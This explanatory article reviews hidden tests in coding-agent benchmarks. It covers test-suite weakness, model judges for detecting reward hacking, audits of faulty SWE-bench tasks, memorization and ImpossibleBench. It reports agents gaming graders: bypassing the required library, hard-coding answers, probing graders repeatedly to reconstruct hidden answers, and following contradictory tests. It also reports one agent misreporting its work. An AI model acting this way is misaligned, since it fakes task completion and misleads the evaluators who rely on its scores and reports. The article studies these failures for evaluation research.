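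The 222 hidden tests operate the table in a browser, so they need a demonstration page that displays it. Each agent made three runs in each of three settings. In one, it had no access to the tests. In the other two, it could run them and see their names and results but not their code. In one of these two, the agent was also told to use the tests "as a development aid, not as the goal".

Ma and colleagues then checked whether the page actually used the library for selecting rows, sorting them, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard:

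| Access to results | Runs | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs with part of the library unused or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 148 to 189 | 0 |
| Yes, but "not as the goal" | 6 | 221 or 222 in five runs, 161 in one | 2 |
| Yes, with looser instructions | 6 | 221 or 222 | 5 |

The run that scored 161 never used the tests. In seven of the other eleven runs, the agent wrote at least one of the four functions directly into the demonstration page. Sometimes the library had its own version that nothing called. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing library code with code that does nothing. All 29 resizing tests still passed in one GPT-5.5 run, while 12 of the 29 failed in a Claude run whose page did use the library. Another GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines with no library and passed 221 tests.

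Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were fair and a correct library would have passed them all. But the tests were also weak, since they accepted work that lacked the library the task asked for. This did little harm when the agents couldn't see test results, because all six of those runs produced a real, if unfinished, library. It mattered once the agents could keep working until the tests passed. A suite that grades independent attempts well may therefore be too weak for an agent that can consult it repeatedly.

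Access to the test results also helped Claude do honest work. In four runs with access, its page used the library for all four functions and passed every test, while its runs without access passed 165 to 189 tests. With one task and three runs per agent in each setting, the study can't show how common either outcome is.

Agents without access checked their own work poorly. They wrote small tests, none of which operated the table in a browser. One agent considered a browser test, decided that its existing tests were enough, and missed 33 behaviours. Withholding the results therefore measures whether an agent can tell when its work is finished, as well as whether it can do the work. Cuadron and Gupta make this part of BOBA-Bench's purpose. The agent never learns the verdict, and they call a submission that fails the tests for its own request a "silent miss".

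An agent that sees test results can discover requirements it could not have worked out from the specification. If `test_missing_title` fails, the agent can try "none", then "no-title", then "untitled", until the test passes. Because it learned the answer from the grader, its final score no longer measures what it could have worked out on its own.

More detailed feedback reveals more about the hidden answers. Suppose a grader reports how far each numerical answer is from the hidden one. If an agent submits 0 and the error is 7, the answer must be 7 or −7, and one more submission shows which. *EdgeBench* (2026) describes an agent that reconstructed the hidden answers to a fluid-flow prediction task this way, over more than 400 submissions. The benchmark's makers responded by giving less detailed feedback, limiting the number of submissions and enforcing waits between them.

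An agent can fit its submission to hidden tests even if it sees only an overall score. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a program to send different decision thresholds to the grader and keep those with the highest accuracy on the hidden data. It called the grader 128 times. The underlying models were legitimate, but the final score partly measured how well the thresholds fitted that data. Benchmark makers who want to give feedback can avoid this by reserving another set of tests for a single final grading.

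### Hidden tests or a model judge

Benchmark makers can also look for cheating by having a language model read the code. *EvilGenie* compared this method with hidden tests on 154 hard programming puzzles and found that adding hidden tests to the model's review improved detection only slightly.

GPT-5, acting as the judge, saw the puzzle and the agent's final code. On the 145 puzzles with sound tests, it wrongly flagged one honest solution and missed no known case of cheating. The hidden tests were less reliable. Across all the puzzles, 14 submissions passed the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test. Human reviewers judged that seven were reward hacking and three were heuristics, meaning shortcuts that work for many inputs but not all. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and each failed only one hidden test.

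Three other heuristic solutions passed both suites. A heuristic that is right for most inputs will often pass ten random tests. *EvilGenie* picks its hidden tests at random from the same collection as the visible ones, so both suites miss the same kinds of errors. Such tests are good at catching hard-coded answers, because almost any new input exposes them, and no hard-coded solution to a sound puzzle passed the hidden tests. SpecBench's hidden tests differ in kind from its visible ones, so they can expose code that works only in the situations the visible tests cover.

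The evidence for the judge is also weaker than its error count suggests. There were only 12 confirmed cases to find. Reviewers examined the submissions flagged by at least one method and spot-checked some of the others, so they could have overlooked cases that every method missed. The programs were short, and *EvilGenie* acknowledges that judges have done worse on larger codebases, including the SWE-bench tasks in ImpossibleBench.

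Nine further puzzles had faulty tests, most of which accepted only one of several correct answers. Codex hard-coded answers in four of these nine, compared with one of the 145 puzzles with sound tests. The rate is uncertain with so few puzzles, but the difference suggests that unfair visible tests can lead agents to hard-code answers, which the hidden tests are meant to detect.

A judge should do better than hidden tests when the program is short and the shortcut is obvious from the code, or when the tests pass for the wrong reason, as with the unused Fluent UI libraries. No number of extra tests on the demonstration page would have revealed that the libraries were unused, but someone who traced which code the page calls could easily find out.

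The judge has to trace the code rather than rely on the agent's description of it. The GPT-5.5 agent whose work contained no library reported at the end that it had implemented reusable components for the table. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that model judges rely too much on the agent's account and tend to dismiss degenerate implementations as engineering flaws. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 caught only 63% of the cheating in that study's examples. Newer judges may do better, but the agents they judge have also improved.

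Hidden tests should do better than a judge on large programs in which no single part looks wrong. A judge could read the database's code for joining and its code for grouping and find both sensible, but a test query that uses both would show that they don't work together. Hidden tests are also cheaper to run, and an agent can't influence them by writing a persuasive comment in its code.

Hidden tests and judges work well together. *EvilGenie* suggests running hidden tests first and sending only the failures to a judge, which saves money but misses any shortcut that passes. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) instead had two models judge 453 GPU programs that had passed a stronger hidden suite and seemed faster than the standard version. The audit confirmed six cheats, just over 1%, so the judges added little there, though they may have missed some.

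Researchers disagree somewhat about which submissions to examine. Khalifa and colleagues count cheating only among submissions that pass the visible tests, because otherwise a model that failed everything would appear never to cheat. But in *EvilGenie*, some agents hard-coded a few answers and still failed the visible tests. Counting only passing submissions makes sense for estimating how much cheating inflates scores, but a researcher who wants to know how often agents try to cheat should include the failed ones.

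### Training with the grader hidden

If withholding the tests forces an agent to check its own work, training it this way might teach it to check better. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) offer some evidence for this in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model, on 1,700 tasks using reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent never saw the tests that graded the requested work.

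The reward was the fraction of tests for the requested behaviour that the agent passed, but a failed regression test reduced it to zero. An agent that passed 3 of 12 new tests and broke nothing scored 0.25, while one that passed all 12 but broke one existing behaviour scored 0.

The trained model did better on all six outside benchmarks the team tried. Its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Some of the individual gains could be due to chance, because the team ran the trained model only once on each benchmark, but the combined improvement is statistically significant (p < 0.001).

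Mehta and colleagues also compared how the original and trained models approached the same tasks. One task required default values for parameters in both named and unnamed functions. The original model's code handled only unnamed functions, and because every test it wrote used an unnamed function, its tests missed the fault that the hidden tests caught. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) calls it "test overfitting" when code passes the tests a model generated but fails the hidden ones. The trained model started with the named example in the specification, then tried several other forms, looking for cases that would prove its reading wrong.

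In another task, the trained model had to write a program that decompresses files, with no existing tool to check it against. It wrote a compressor first, so that it could compress data, decompress it and see whether the result matched the original.

Mehta and colleagues attribute the wider testing to the hidden grader. An agent that can't see the grading tests has to rely on its own, so attempts that test the whole requirement catch more mistakes and earn more reward. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the team didn't train a second model on the same tasks with visible tests. The unusually precise specifications, or the partial credit for meeting each requirement, could also have encouraged thorough testing. The comparisons came mainly from tasks that the original model failed and the trained one solved, where improvements are easiest to find. The team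 also works for Surge AI, which built the tasks.

The training process did use the hidden results, through the reward. But it went through the tasks only about once, with eight attempts at each, and the model could not use an attempt's result to revise that attempt. By contrast, in the Fluent UI runs with access to the tests, Claude ran the same 222 tests between 35 and 114 times and could change its code after each test run.

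## How often published benchmarks misgrade

Anyone who scores or trains an agent with hidden tests assumes that the tests are usually right. Published estimates of how often they are wrong vary widely, partly because some auditors count faulty tasks and others count wrong verdicts on submissions. Auditors also choose their tasks differently, and that choice can matter more than their findings.

OpenAI has published three audits that relied on human reviewers:

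| | August 2024 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | SWE-bench | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks |
| Tasks that people reviewed | 1,699, chosen at random | 138 that a model often failed | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Reviewers per task | 3 | At least 6 | 5 |
| Faulty, as a share of reviewed tasks | 68.3% | 59.4% | 87.1% |
| Faulty, as a share of the benchmark | About 68% | At least 16.4% | 34.1% |

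### From 1,699 tasks to 500

For the 2024 screening, OpenAI trained annotators on 50 tasks that its engineers had labelled, and accepted only annotators who passed a test. The annotators flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Many tasks received both flags. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, or about 1,160, for these and a few other problems.

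That left about 539 tasks, slightly more than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI kept as many as it could of the tasks that would take a developer over an hour, then chose the rest at random. So Verified leaves out a few dozen tasks that had no known fault.

The 68.3% figure is probably too high, because a severe rating from any one of the three annotators was enough to remove a task. If each annotator independently gave 10% of sound tasks a severe rating by mistake, together they would remove 27% of them. OpenAI accepted that the screening was "likely to be overzealous" because it wanted to be confident in the tasks that remained.

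The figure also gives little information about weak tests, because annotators rated whether the tests would reject good solutions but had only a free-text field for reporting that the tests might accept bad ones.

GPT-4o's score doubled on the screened tasks, possibly because they were easier. To check this, OpenAI compared tasks that annotators expected to take about the same time and found that scores had risen within these groups too, as they would if the screening had removed impossible tasks. This isn't conclusive, since the tasks that annotators found unclear may also have been the harder ones in each group.

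### Auditing the tasks that a model fails

Even this strict screening let many faulty tasks through. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI ran o3, one of its older models, 64 times on every Verified task and picked out the 138 that it didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%):

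- 49 tasks (35.5%) had narrow tests, which enforce details of the implementation that the description leaves open.
- 26 tasks (18.8%) had wide tests, which check functionality that the description doesn't mention.
- 7 tasks (5.1%) had other faults.

The audit's 59.4% fault rate applies only to the SWE-bench Verified tasks that a model struggled with, not to the whole benchmark. Unfair tests make a task harder to pass, so they are overrepresented among the tasks that a model fails. For example, if 100 of 500 tasks were faulty, and a model struggled with 80 of these and 60 of the 400 sound ones, an audit of those 140 difficult tasks would find 57% faulty, although the true rate would be 20%. These numbers are invented but close to the real ones, so the audit is compatible with a rate of about 20% for the whole benchmark.

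The audit doesn't establish what share of Verified's tasks are unfair, because nobody in it looked at the other 362 tasks. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of Verified. That is a minimum if the reviewers were right about them, and the true share could be a good deal higher. o3 passed the remaining tasks consistently, so their tests accept the kind of solution o3 tends to write, but they may reject other correct solutions. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges reviewed all 500 tasks, and both flagged 23%.

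The audit's sample probably underrepresents weak tests, because a test that accepts bad work makes its task easier to pass. Most such tasks would be among the 362 that the audit skipped. To find them, an auditor would have to start from the tasks that models pass.

### Why two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro disagreed

In July 2026 OpenAI began with an automated filter, which read the instructions, the tests and some models' attempts for all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The filter flagged 286. These then went through two reviews:

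1. Agents built on Codex investigated each task several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
2. Five software engineers examined each task and escalated their disagreements. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Both percentages include the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, although neither review covered them. If 10% of those were also broken, the engineers' total would rise to about 293, or 40% of the benchmark.

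On the other hand, the engineers may have judged too many of the tasks they did see to be faulty. The filter had flagged all of these tasks, and OpenAI doesn't describe mixing in any unflagged ones for comparison, so we can't tell from the audit how often five engineers looking for faults would condemn an ordinary task. Adding a few dozen unflagged tasks without telling the reviewers would have helped with both problems.

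The two reviews differed partly because the reviewers had different evidence. The engineers first judged each task from its description, tests and reference solution, and only then read the filter's analysis. The agents also had the repository, so they probably excused some tests that look unfair without the code.

The agents and the engineers differed most on low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The agents' review put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category, about 30 tasks, while the engineers gave it as the main fault in 9.4%, about 69 tasks. Reviewers can usually spot an overly strict test from a sensible patch that failed, but a weak test produces only a pass. To find a weak test, they have to think of a case that nobody tested and decide whether a reasonable suite would have included it, which people can easily disagree about.

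OpenAI concludes that the agents' review was conservative. That seems likely for weak tests, where even the engineers' figure of 9.4% is probably too low. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are a poor source of evidence about tests that accept wrong solutions. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests also rejected previously passing patches in most of the Pro tasks they sampled.

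When the agents identified a type of fault, the engineers' judgments overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports this as the two sides agreeing in 74% of cases, but the figure measures agreement on the type of fault, not on whether the task was broken. The engineers often chose several labels for one task, so some mismatch was inevitable.

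The total also depends on the threshold for calling a task broken. For all of the 286 tasks, the engineers' most common label was something other than "not broken", yet they counted only 249 as broken. The other 37 presumably had faults that were too mild or too disputed to count.

OpenAI changed its categories between the two audits of 2026:

| February 2026 | July 2026 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
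| Narrow tests | Overly strict tests | The tests enforce details that the prompt doesn't specify |
| Wide tests | Underspecified prompts | The tests check behaviour that the prompt omits |
| No separate category | Low-coverage tests | Incomplete fixes pass |
| No separate category | Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour |

The first two changed only in name, but the other two make the totals hard to compare. February's count consists almost entirely of tasks that reject correct solutions, while July's also includes tasks that accept wrong ones, so the difference between the two percentages doesn't show which benchmark is less fair to agents.

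### Other audits, and Scale AI's side

The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a post on the forum LessWrong called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 randomly sampled Pro tasks using Claude. Random sampling avoids the selection problem, but the post relies heavily on one model's reading of the tasks.

Lenient tests were among the most common faults. In a task from NodeBB, a program for running internet forums, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address. Both of the task's tests supply an email address, so neither checks the new behaviour. The post suggests that the benchmark's makers had collected any change that touched a test file, even if it only updated old tests to fit a new function signature.

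Another task's tests reject correct solutions and accept wrong ones. The project flipt has an operator that should be true when a value is missing from a list, but its developers accidentally made it identical to the opposite operator. They later fixed this, but the benchmark uses the tests from before the fix. For the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, the correct result is "true" but the test expects "false", so a solution has to repeat the developers' mistake to pass.

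The post also criticizes "requirements inflation", where Pro's added requirements go far beyond what an agent needs to pass the tests and include implementation details that no test checks. A submission can omit these required details and still pass.

A reader commenting on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported auditing the whole set and finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests. That range is below both of OpenAI's totals, but it leaves out tasks whose only fault is weak tests. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a September 2026 revision, revised 102 of 119 tasks with reported problems, 75 of them for narrow tests. It started from those reports, so it can't be used to estimate how many faulty tasks went unreported.

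Scale AI doesn't seem to have replied publicly to OpenAI's audit. When the company released the benchmark, Deng and colleagues wrote that people had verified every task and added enough context to make it solvable. According to their leaderboard page, these people checked whether the tests were relevant and gave stable results. A test can meet both conditions and still be unfair. For example, the `slugify` test that imports `_words` checks the right function and gives the same result every time.

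The benchmark's makers had fixed some problems before the audit. Deng and colleagues announced in a note dated 9 February in their code repository that they had removed some outdated tests, including ones that required the year to be 2025. Such a test would presumably have failed every solution from 1 January 2026. The commenter on LessWrong reported the ambiguous tasks to the same repository but got no answer. Dan and colleagues' engineers later repaired or dropped about two thirds of the public tasks.

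### What errors do to a score

A count of faulty tasks doesn't say how wrong a score is. For that, one needs to know how often the tests give the wrong verdict on a submission. Let *p* be the share of tasks that an agent truly solves, *r* the share of its correct submissions that the tests reject, and *a* the share of its wrong submissions that they accept. Then:

observed score = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

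Suppose a benchmark's tests reject 20% of correct solutions (*r* = 0.2) and accept 10% of wrong ones (*a* = 0.1). An agent that truly solves 60% of the tasks scores 52%, with 48 points from correct solutions that pass and 4 from wrong solutions that pass. An agent that truly solves 70% scores 59%, with 56 points from correct solutions and 3 from wrong ones. Both scores are too low, and the real difference of 10 points has shrunk to 7.

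The same formula can be written as *a* + *p*(1 − *r* − *a*), so the errors multiply every difference between agents by 1 − *r* − *a*, here 0.7. Because a smaller difference is harder to distinguish from luck, a benchmark with these error rates would need a little over twice as many tasks to separate the two agents as reliably as one with perfect tests.

Errors can raise a score as well as lower it. With these rates, an agent that solved nothing would score 10% and one that solved everything would score 80%. The two kinds of error cancel out when *p* equals *a* ÷ (*a* + *r*), which is one third here. Scores are too high for agents below that level and too low for agents above it. As models improve, false rejections matter more and false acceptances matter less, because there is more correct work to reject and less incorrect work to accept.

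This assumes that *r* and *a* are the same for every agent, which is often untrue. Suppose the agent that solves 60% of the tasks has learned the original projects' naming conventions, so the tests reject only 5% of its correct work. Its score rises to 61%, higher than the 59% scored by the agent that solves 70%.

One also can't use the share of broken tasks as *r*. If 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rejected every submission, no agent could score above 70%, but the best result had reached 80.3% by the time of OpenAI's audit. If the 30% estimate is right, that agent must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these tasks have weak tests that are easy to pass. On others, the agent may have guessed what the tests required, remembered it, or found it in the repository's history. According to The Decoder, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding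 index in mid-June because some models had copied solutions from that history.

### Datacurve's 8.5% and 24%

Datacurve tried to measure wrong verdicts directly in an audit published alongside its DeepSWE benchmark in May 2026. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes the method. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro and 30 from DeepSWE. Ten model configurations attempted each task three times, for 900 attempts per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem, and Datacurve compared the model's judgments with the tests' verdicts.

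VentureBeat writes that Pro's tests accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, which suggests that *a* is 0.085 and *r* is 0.24. But the same article reports that the tests were wrong on 32% of all attempts, which is impossible with those values of *a* and *r*.

The share of attempts with a wrong verdict is *pr* + (1 − *p*)*a*. This is an average of *r* and *a*, weighted by the share of attempts that were correct, so it lies between them. If *a* were 8.5% and *r* were 24%, the tests would be wrong on at most 24% of attempts, whatever the agents submitted. But the two figures add up to 32.5%, so they are almost certainly shares of all attempts, with a wrong patch passing in 8.5% and a correct patch failing in 24%.

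Read this way, the audit implies higher error rates for Pro than the usual wording suggests. Suppose that half of the attempts passed. Subtracting the 8.5% of all attempts that passed wrongly and adding the 24% that failed wrongly gives 65.5% correct patches. The tests then rejected 24 of every 65.5 correct patches, so *r* is about 37%, and accepted 8.5 of every 34.5 wrong ones, so *a* is about 25%.

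There are good reasons not to rely on these numbers, though. The 900 attempts cover only 30 tasks. If a task's tests tend to be wrong about most of its correct patches or none of them, the effective sample is not much larger than 30, and the 24% has a margin of error of around 15 percentage points either way. The judge was also a model, and no human reviewers settled its disagreements with the tests. Datacurve was launching a competing benchmark. VentureBeat points out this interest, but notes that the company published its tasks and the agents' full records, so others can check the work.

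The results for DeepSWE are the most doubtful. Datacurve's judge found that DeepSWE's tests wrongly accepted 0.3% of attempts and wrongly rejected 1.1%. Yao and colleagues' later audit with TestJack implies that about 20% of all DeepSWE submissions were wrong but passed. The two audits covered different agents, and TestJack may be too strict in places, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. Datacurve's judge probably missed many wrong patches that passed. If it also missed them on Pro, its 8.5% figure for Pro is too low. TestJack's figure for Pro was 15%.

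The 24% figure has better support, at least in its direction, because OpenAI's reviewers also found many Pro tasks whose tests reject correct work. In one of Datacurve's examples, a correct patch failed because the tests import a private helper function from the original solution.

### Correcting the scores

Anyone with a list of the faulty tasks could leave them out and recalculate the scores without estimating *r* or *a*. In 2024 OpenAI released all of its annotations, and later researchers have used them to test their own auditing methods. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that for SWE-Bench Pro, the company published its finding that about 30% of the tasks are broken but not the label for each task, so readers can't tell which ones to leave out.

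Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail. It would include what reviewers checked and removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did to prevent leaks, and a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. The second score would need careful interpretation, because the cleaner part may be easier. Publishing both scores with the labels would at least let readers check whether it is.

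He wants the same rule for companies' private benchmarks, which outsiders can't audit. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but didn't disclose what the benchmark contained or how anyone had vetted it. With the error rates from the example above, that 4.6-point gain would correspond to a real gain of 6.6 points. It could also correspond to no real improvement if the newer model were only better at guessing what the tests require.

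## What bad tests do to benchmark data

A newer model may be better than an older one at guessing what the tests require, but it may also remember the requirements. Most coding benchmarks take their tasks from public repositories, so a model's training data may include the original fix, its tests and the discussion around them. This contamination can raise any score, but it helps most on tasks with unfair tests.

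For example, one `slugify` test requires "untitled" for a missing title. Skill alone wouldn't lead an agent to that string, but an agent that saw the original project in training may write it.

Suppose a benchmark has 450 fair tasks and 50 unfair ones, which have a requirement the agent can't discover. One agent remembers none of the original fixes. It solves 90% of the fair tasks and guesses the requirement in 10% of the unfair ones, so it passes 410. A second agent is equally skilled but remembers the original fix for 40% of the tasks in each group. Memory adds only 18 passes on the fair tasks, because the agent would have solved most of them anyway. It also adds 18 on the unfair tasks, although they make up a tenth of the benchmark. As agents become more skilled, memory adds fewer passes on fair tasks but just as many on unfair ones.

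### A parameter from the release notes

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models. For example, GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of these, django-14725, is to add a way to stop a group of web forms from creating new records. Its tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify.

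GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and the possibility that the code might predate it. The model then decides to add the parameter because "Hidden tests will check new behavior." OpenAI concludes that the model had information from Django's release notes, which list the parameter under version 4.1.

This is strong evidence of memory, since the model named a feature that the code it was given didn't yet have. But remembering release notes is different from remembering a benchmark's solution, and knowing a library's later versions is often useful in real work. The knowledge is a problem here because the test required a specific name. If the test had accepted any sensible name, the memory would have helped little. OpenAI published the reasoning for only this one task, so some of the other 30 passes may have come from good guesses.

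### Fifteen turns to draw out the answer

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, reference solution and tests, and up to 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it remembered. It could change its prompts between turns and even write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new detail about the task had appeared. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published:

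| Model | What the prompt contained | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The task ID and part of the issue's title | The fix, including its exact new condition |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The task ID and a short description of the change | The file, the method, and a code comment word for word |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The task ID | Details of the issue, the new pattern for valid usernames, and the line numbers |

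The Gemini example is the most convincing because the prompt revealed so little. The Claude example is weaker than it looks. The fix for that task deleted the comment and the lines below it, so what Claude recited was old code that any agent working on the task could read.

OpenAI concludes that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the tasks and solutions, which seems right. But it published examples and no rates, so the probe doesn't show which model has memorized the most or how many points memorization adds to a score. GPT-5 also had the answers when it questioned the models, so an agent working normally may recall less. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same probe found rarer and milder cases of memorization, and no model produced a complete reference patch.

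In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues split each SWE-bench Verified issue into pieces and revealed them one at a time to models that couldn't see the repository. Every model recalled something specific on more than 65% of the tasks, if only the name of a file or function. On more than 18%, it recalled parts of the patch or the tests. The lower figure is safer evidence of recall, because a model that knows Django well can often work out which file to change. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), o3 named the right file from the issue text alone on up to 76% of Verified tasks.

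Other researchers check whether agents remember the original fix by comparing passing patches with it. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that agents' solutions to its tasks were far from copies. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, also checked whether agents did better on older bugs or more popular projects, and found almost no correlation with either. These checks can rule out wholesale copying, but not the kind of memory that helps an agent pass unfair tests. An agent may need to remember only the name `edit_only`, and the rest of its patch can look nothing like the original.

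### How a model scored 97%

On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), passing 485 of the 500 tasks (97.00%). Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because it considers the scores saturated. Yet OpenAI's reviewers had found faults in 82 of the tasks, which the company described as extremely difficult or impossible "even for the most capable model or human". Claude must have passed at least 67 of these, even if all 15 of its failures were among them.

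By the same arithmetic, Claude passed at least 102 (87%) of the 117 tasks that both of Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged. The top 30 submissions in their study averaged 31% on those tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, second on the Vals AI leaderboard, passed all 45 tasks that OpenAI's annotators had expected to take more than an hour. The judges had flagged 58% of those 45 tasks.

One explanation is that the audits overcount. Epoch AI once described Verified's error rate as relatively low, although its current results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, labels the benchmark "Flawed". The audits also count unfair tests that an agent will pass if it happens to make the same choice as the original developer. So 97% is compatible with a large share of unfair tests, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's word "impossible" unless the models remembered the answers.

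Overcounting can't explain the rise from 31% to at least 87%, though, because the flagged tasks stayed the same. The flagged tasks weren't simply harder either, since the earlier agents did far worse on them than on unflagged tasks of similar length. The newer models must be meeting requirements that the older ones missed.

Some of those requirements may be in the repository, which Aggarwal and Hu's judges couldn't read but a more thorough agent could.

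A model may also have learned how a project's developers tend to name things, without remembering the particular fix. The name `get_annotation` is a plausible guess for a function that sits beside `get_visibility`. An agent can also guard against a wrong guess, for example by accepting a parameter under two names. Zhong and colleagues saw something similar when they hid the tests in ImpossibleBench. Few attempts still passed, and most of those seemed to have code general enough to handle unexpected tests.

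Careful reading or a feel for conventions would rarely produce the exact wording of an unstated error message, so when a model reproduces that wording, memory is the most likely explanation. OpenAI's February post printed two answers, `get_annotation` and `edit_only`, and any model with later training data may have been trained on it. Answers left in the test environment also produce false passes, even when the model has memorized none of them.

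The 97% probably reflects some of each, and the published evidence doesn't show how much is memory.

### Telling memory from skill

The check for undiscoverable requirements solves part of the puzzle. If a researcher could replace `edit_only` with another name in the hidden tests and the reference solution without changing anything the agent can read, then any agent that passed the original test either remembered the name or guessed it. If the replacement would also require changing something the agent can read, the audit overcounted.

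A model can produce the same patch from memory or by guessing well, so telling the two apart requires tasks that it can't have seen. A researcher could collect fixes that the same projects made after the model's training ended, and choose those whose tests depend as much on unstated details. A model that still passed 87% of them would be very good at guessing, while a fall back towards 31% would mean that most of its earlier success came from memory.

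Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but on all kinds of tasks. They disguised the Verified repositories without changing what the code does. They reworded the issues, renamed files, classes and functions, reordered definitions, and rewrote code near the fix. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. Four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, with the largest drop for a model that the team tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the issue made little or no difference.

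The disguise might lower scores because strange names make code harder to understand. As a control, the team ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model, and it solved 19 with the disguise and 19 without it. This suggests that the disguise removes familiarity and doesn't make the tasks harder. But the model lost about a quarter of its passes on Verified, and the same loss on the newer tasks would be only four or five passes. The control also covers only one model.

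A drop in score after renaming doesn't by itself prove memorization, because the tests may be unfair. According to *ALIAS* (2026), renaming cut Claude Opus 4.8's score from 28.3% to 18.2% on TLA⁺-Bench, where models write formal descriptions of systems. Most of the drop came from configuration names that the grader requires but the task description never states. The model could presumably supply the original names from memory or habit, but had no way to know the new ones.

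A more direct experiment would disguise the repositories, make sure the tests still accepted the original names, and compare flagged tasks with unflagged ones. If unfair tests reward memory, scores should fall more on the flagged tasks. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports a suggestive result. After it excluded the tasks it had identified as contaminated, the scores of the top ten Verified submissions fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms, and by more than 20% on tasks expected to take one to four hours. *BenchChecker* infers that models rely more on memory when a bug is hard. But longer tasks also have more unfair tests, so some of the larger drop may come from requirements that an agent could meet only by remembering them.

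### Impossible tests on purpose

The tests in ImpossibleBench contradict the agent's instructions, so skill can't explain a pass. Zhong and colleagues created these tests themselves, so no model could have remembered the answers from training. An agent that passes must have followed the tests against its instructions.

They altered the tests in two ways. One version changes a single expected value, so a function that should return 4, for example, must return 5 to pass. The other keeps the original check and adds a second that contradicts it. They discarded any altered SWE-bench test that the original fix or an empty patch could pass. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in the first version and 54% in the second.

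These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On contradictory LiveCodeBench puzzles, GPT-5's rate ranged from 92% with the loosest prompt, which told it to pass all the tests, to 1% with the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if a test looked wrong. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory checks, letting GPT-5 end the attempt by asking for human help cut its rate from 54% to 9%. The same option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

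Passing an altered test doesn't always prove that an agent cheated. In one published example, astropy-14096, an error message should name a missing attribute instead of the property that reads it. The altered test requires the message to match both names. A message that says which attribute is missing and which property needed it would satisfy both checks and arguably the specification. The team's filter couldn't catch this because it checked only the original fix and the empty patch.

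Benchmark makers could use the same idea to detect memorized answers. Tasks that require a name the model can't discover could be run separately and left out of the main score. A model that passed many of them would probably have seen the answers. OpenAI's 31 tasks served this purpose by accident.

### Rankings

Repairing tests changed leaderboard rankings both when SWE-ABS strengthened them and when Aggarwal and Hu loosened them. But Ding found that removing tests that depend on hidden names did not change the overall ranking. If the leading models were all trained on the same repositories, memorization may raise their scores by similar amounts without changing their order.

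Contamination is probably less of a problem for comparing two agents that use the same model than for comparing models from different companies. With the exclusions in *BenchChecker*, each of the seven submissions in the Verified top ten that used Claude 4 models lost between 8% and 11% of its score. On Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark in several programming languages, the relative losses of agents built on the same model differed by at most 3.3 points.

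### Training on faulty graders

Developers also use hidden tests to train agents, and unfair tests can teach a model to imitate the original project. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks taken from GitHub. Claude and GPT models rated every check in the fail-to-pass tests. To confirm a suspected fault, an agent had to write an alternative fix that followed the issue and show that the test rejected it. By this standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks judged had a test that rejects correct fixes.

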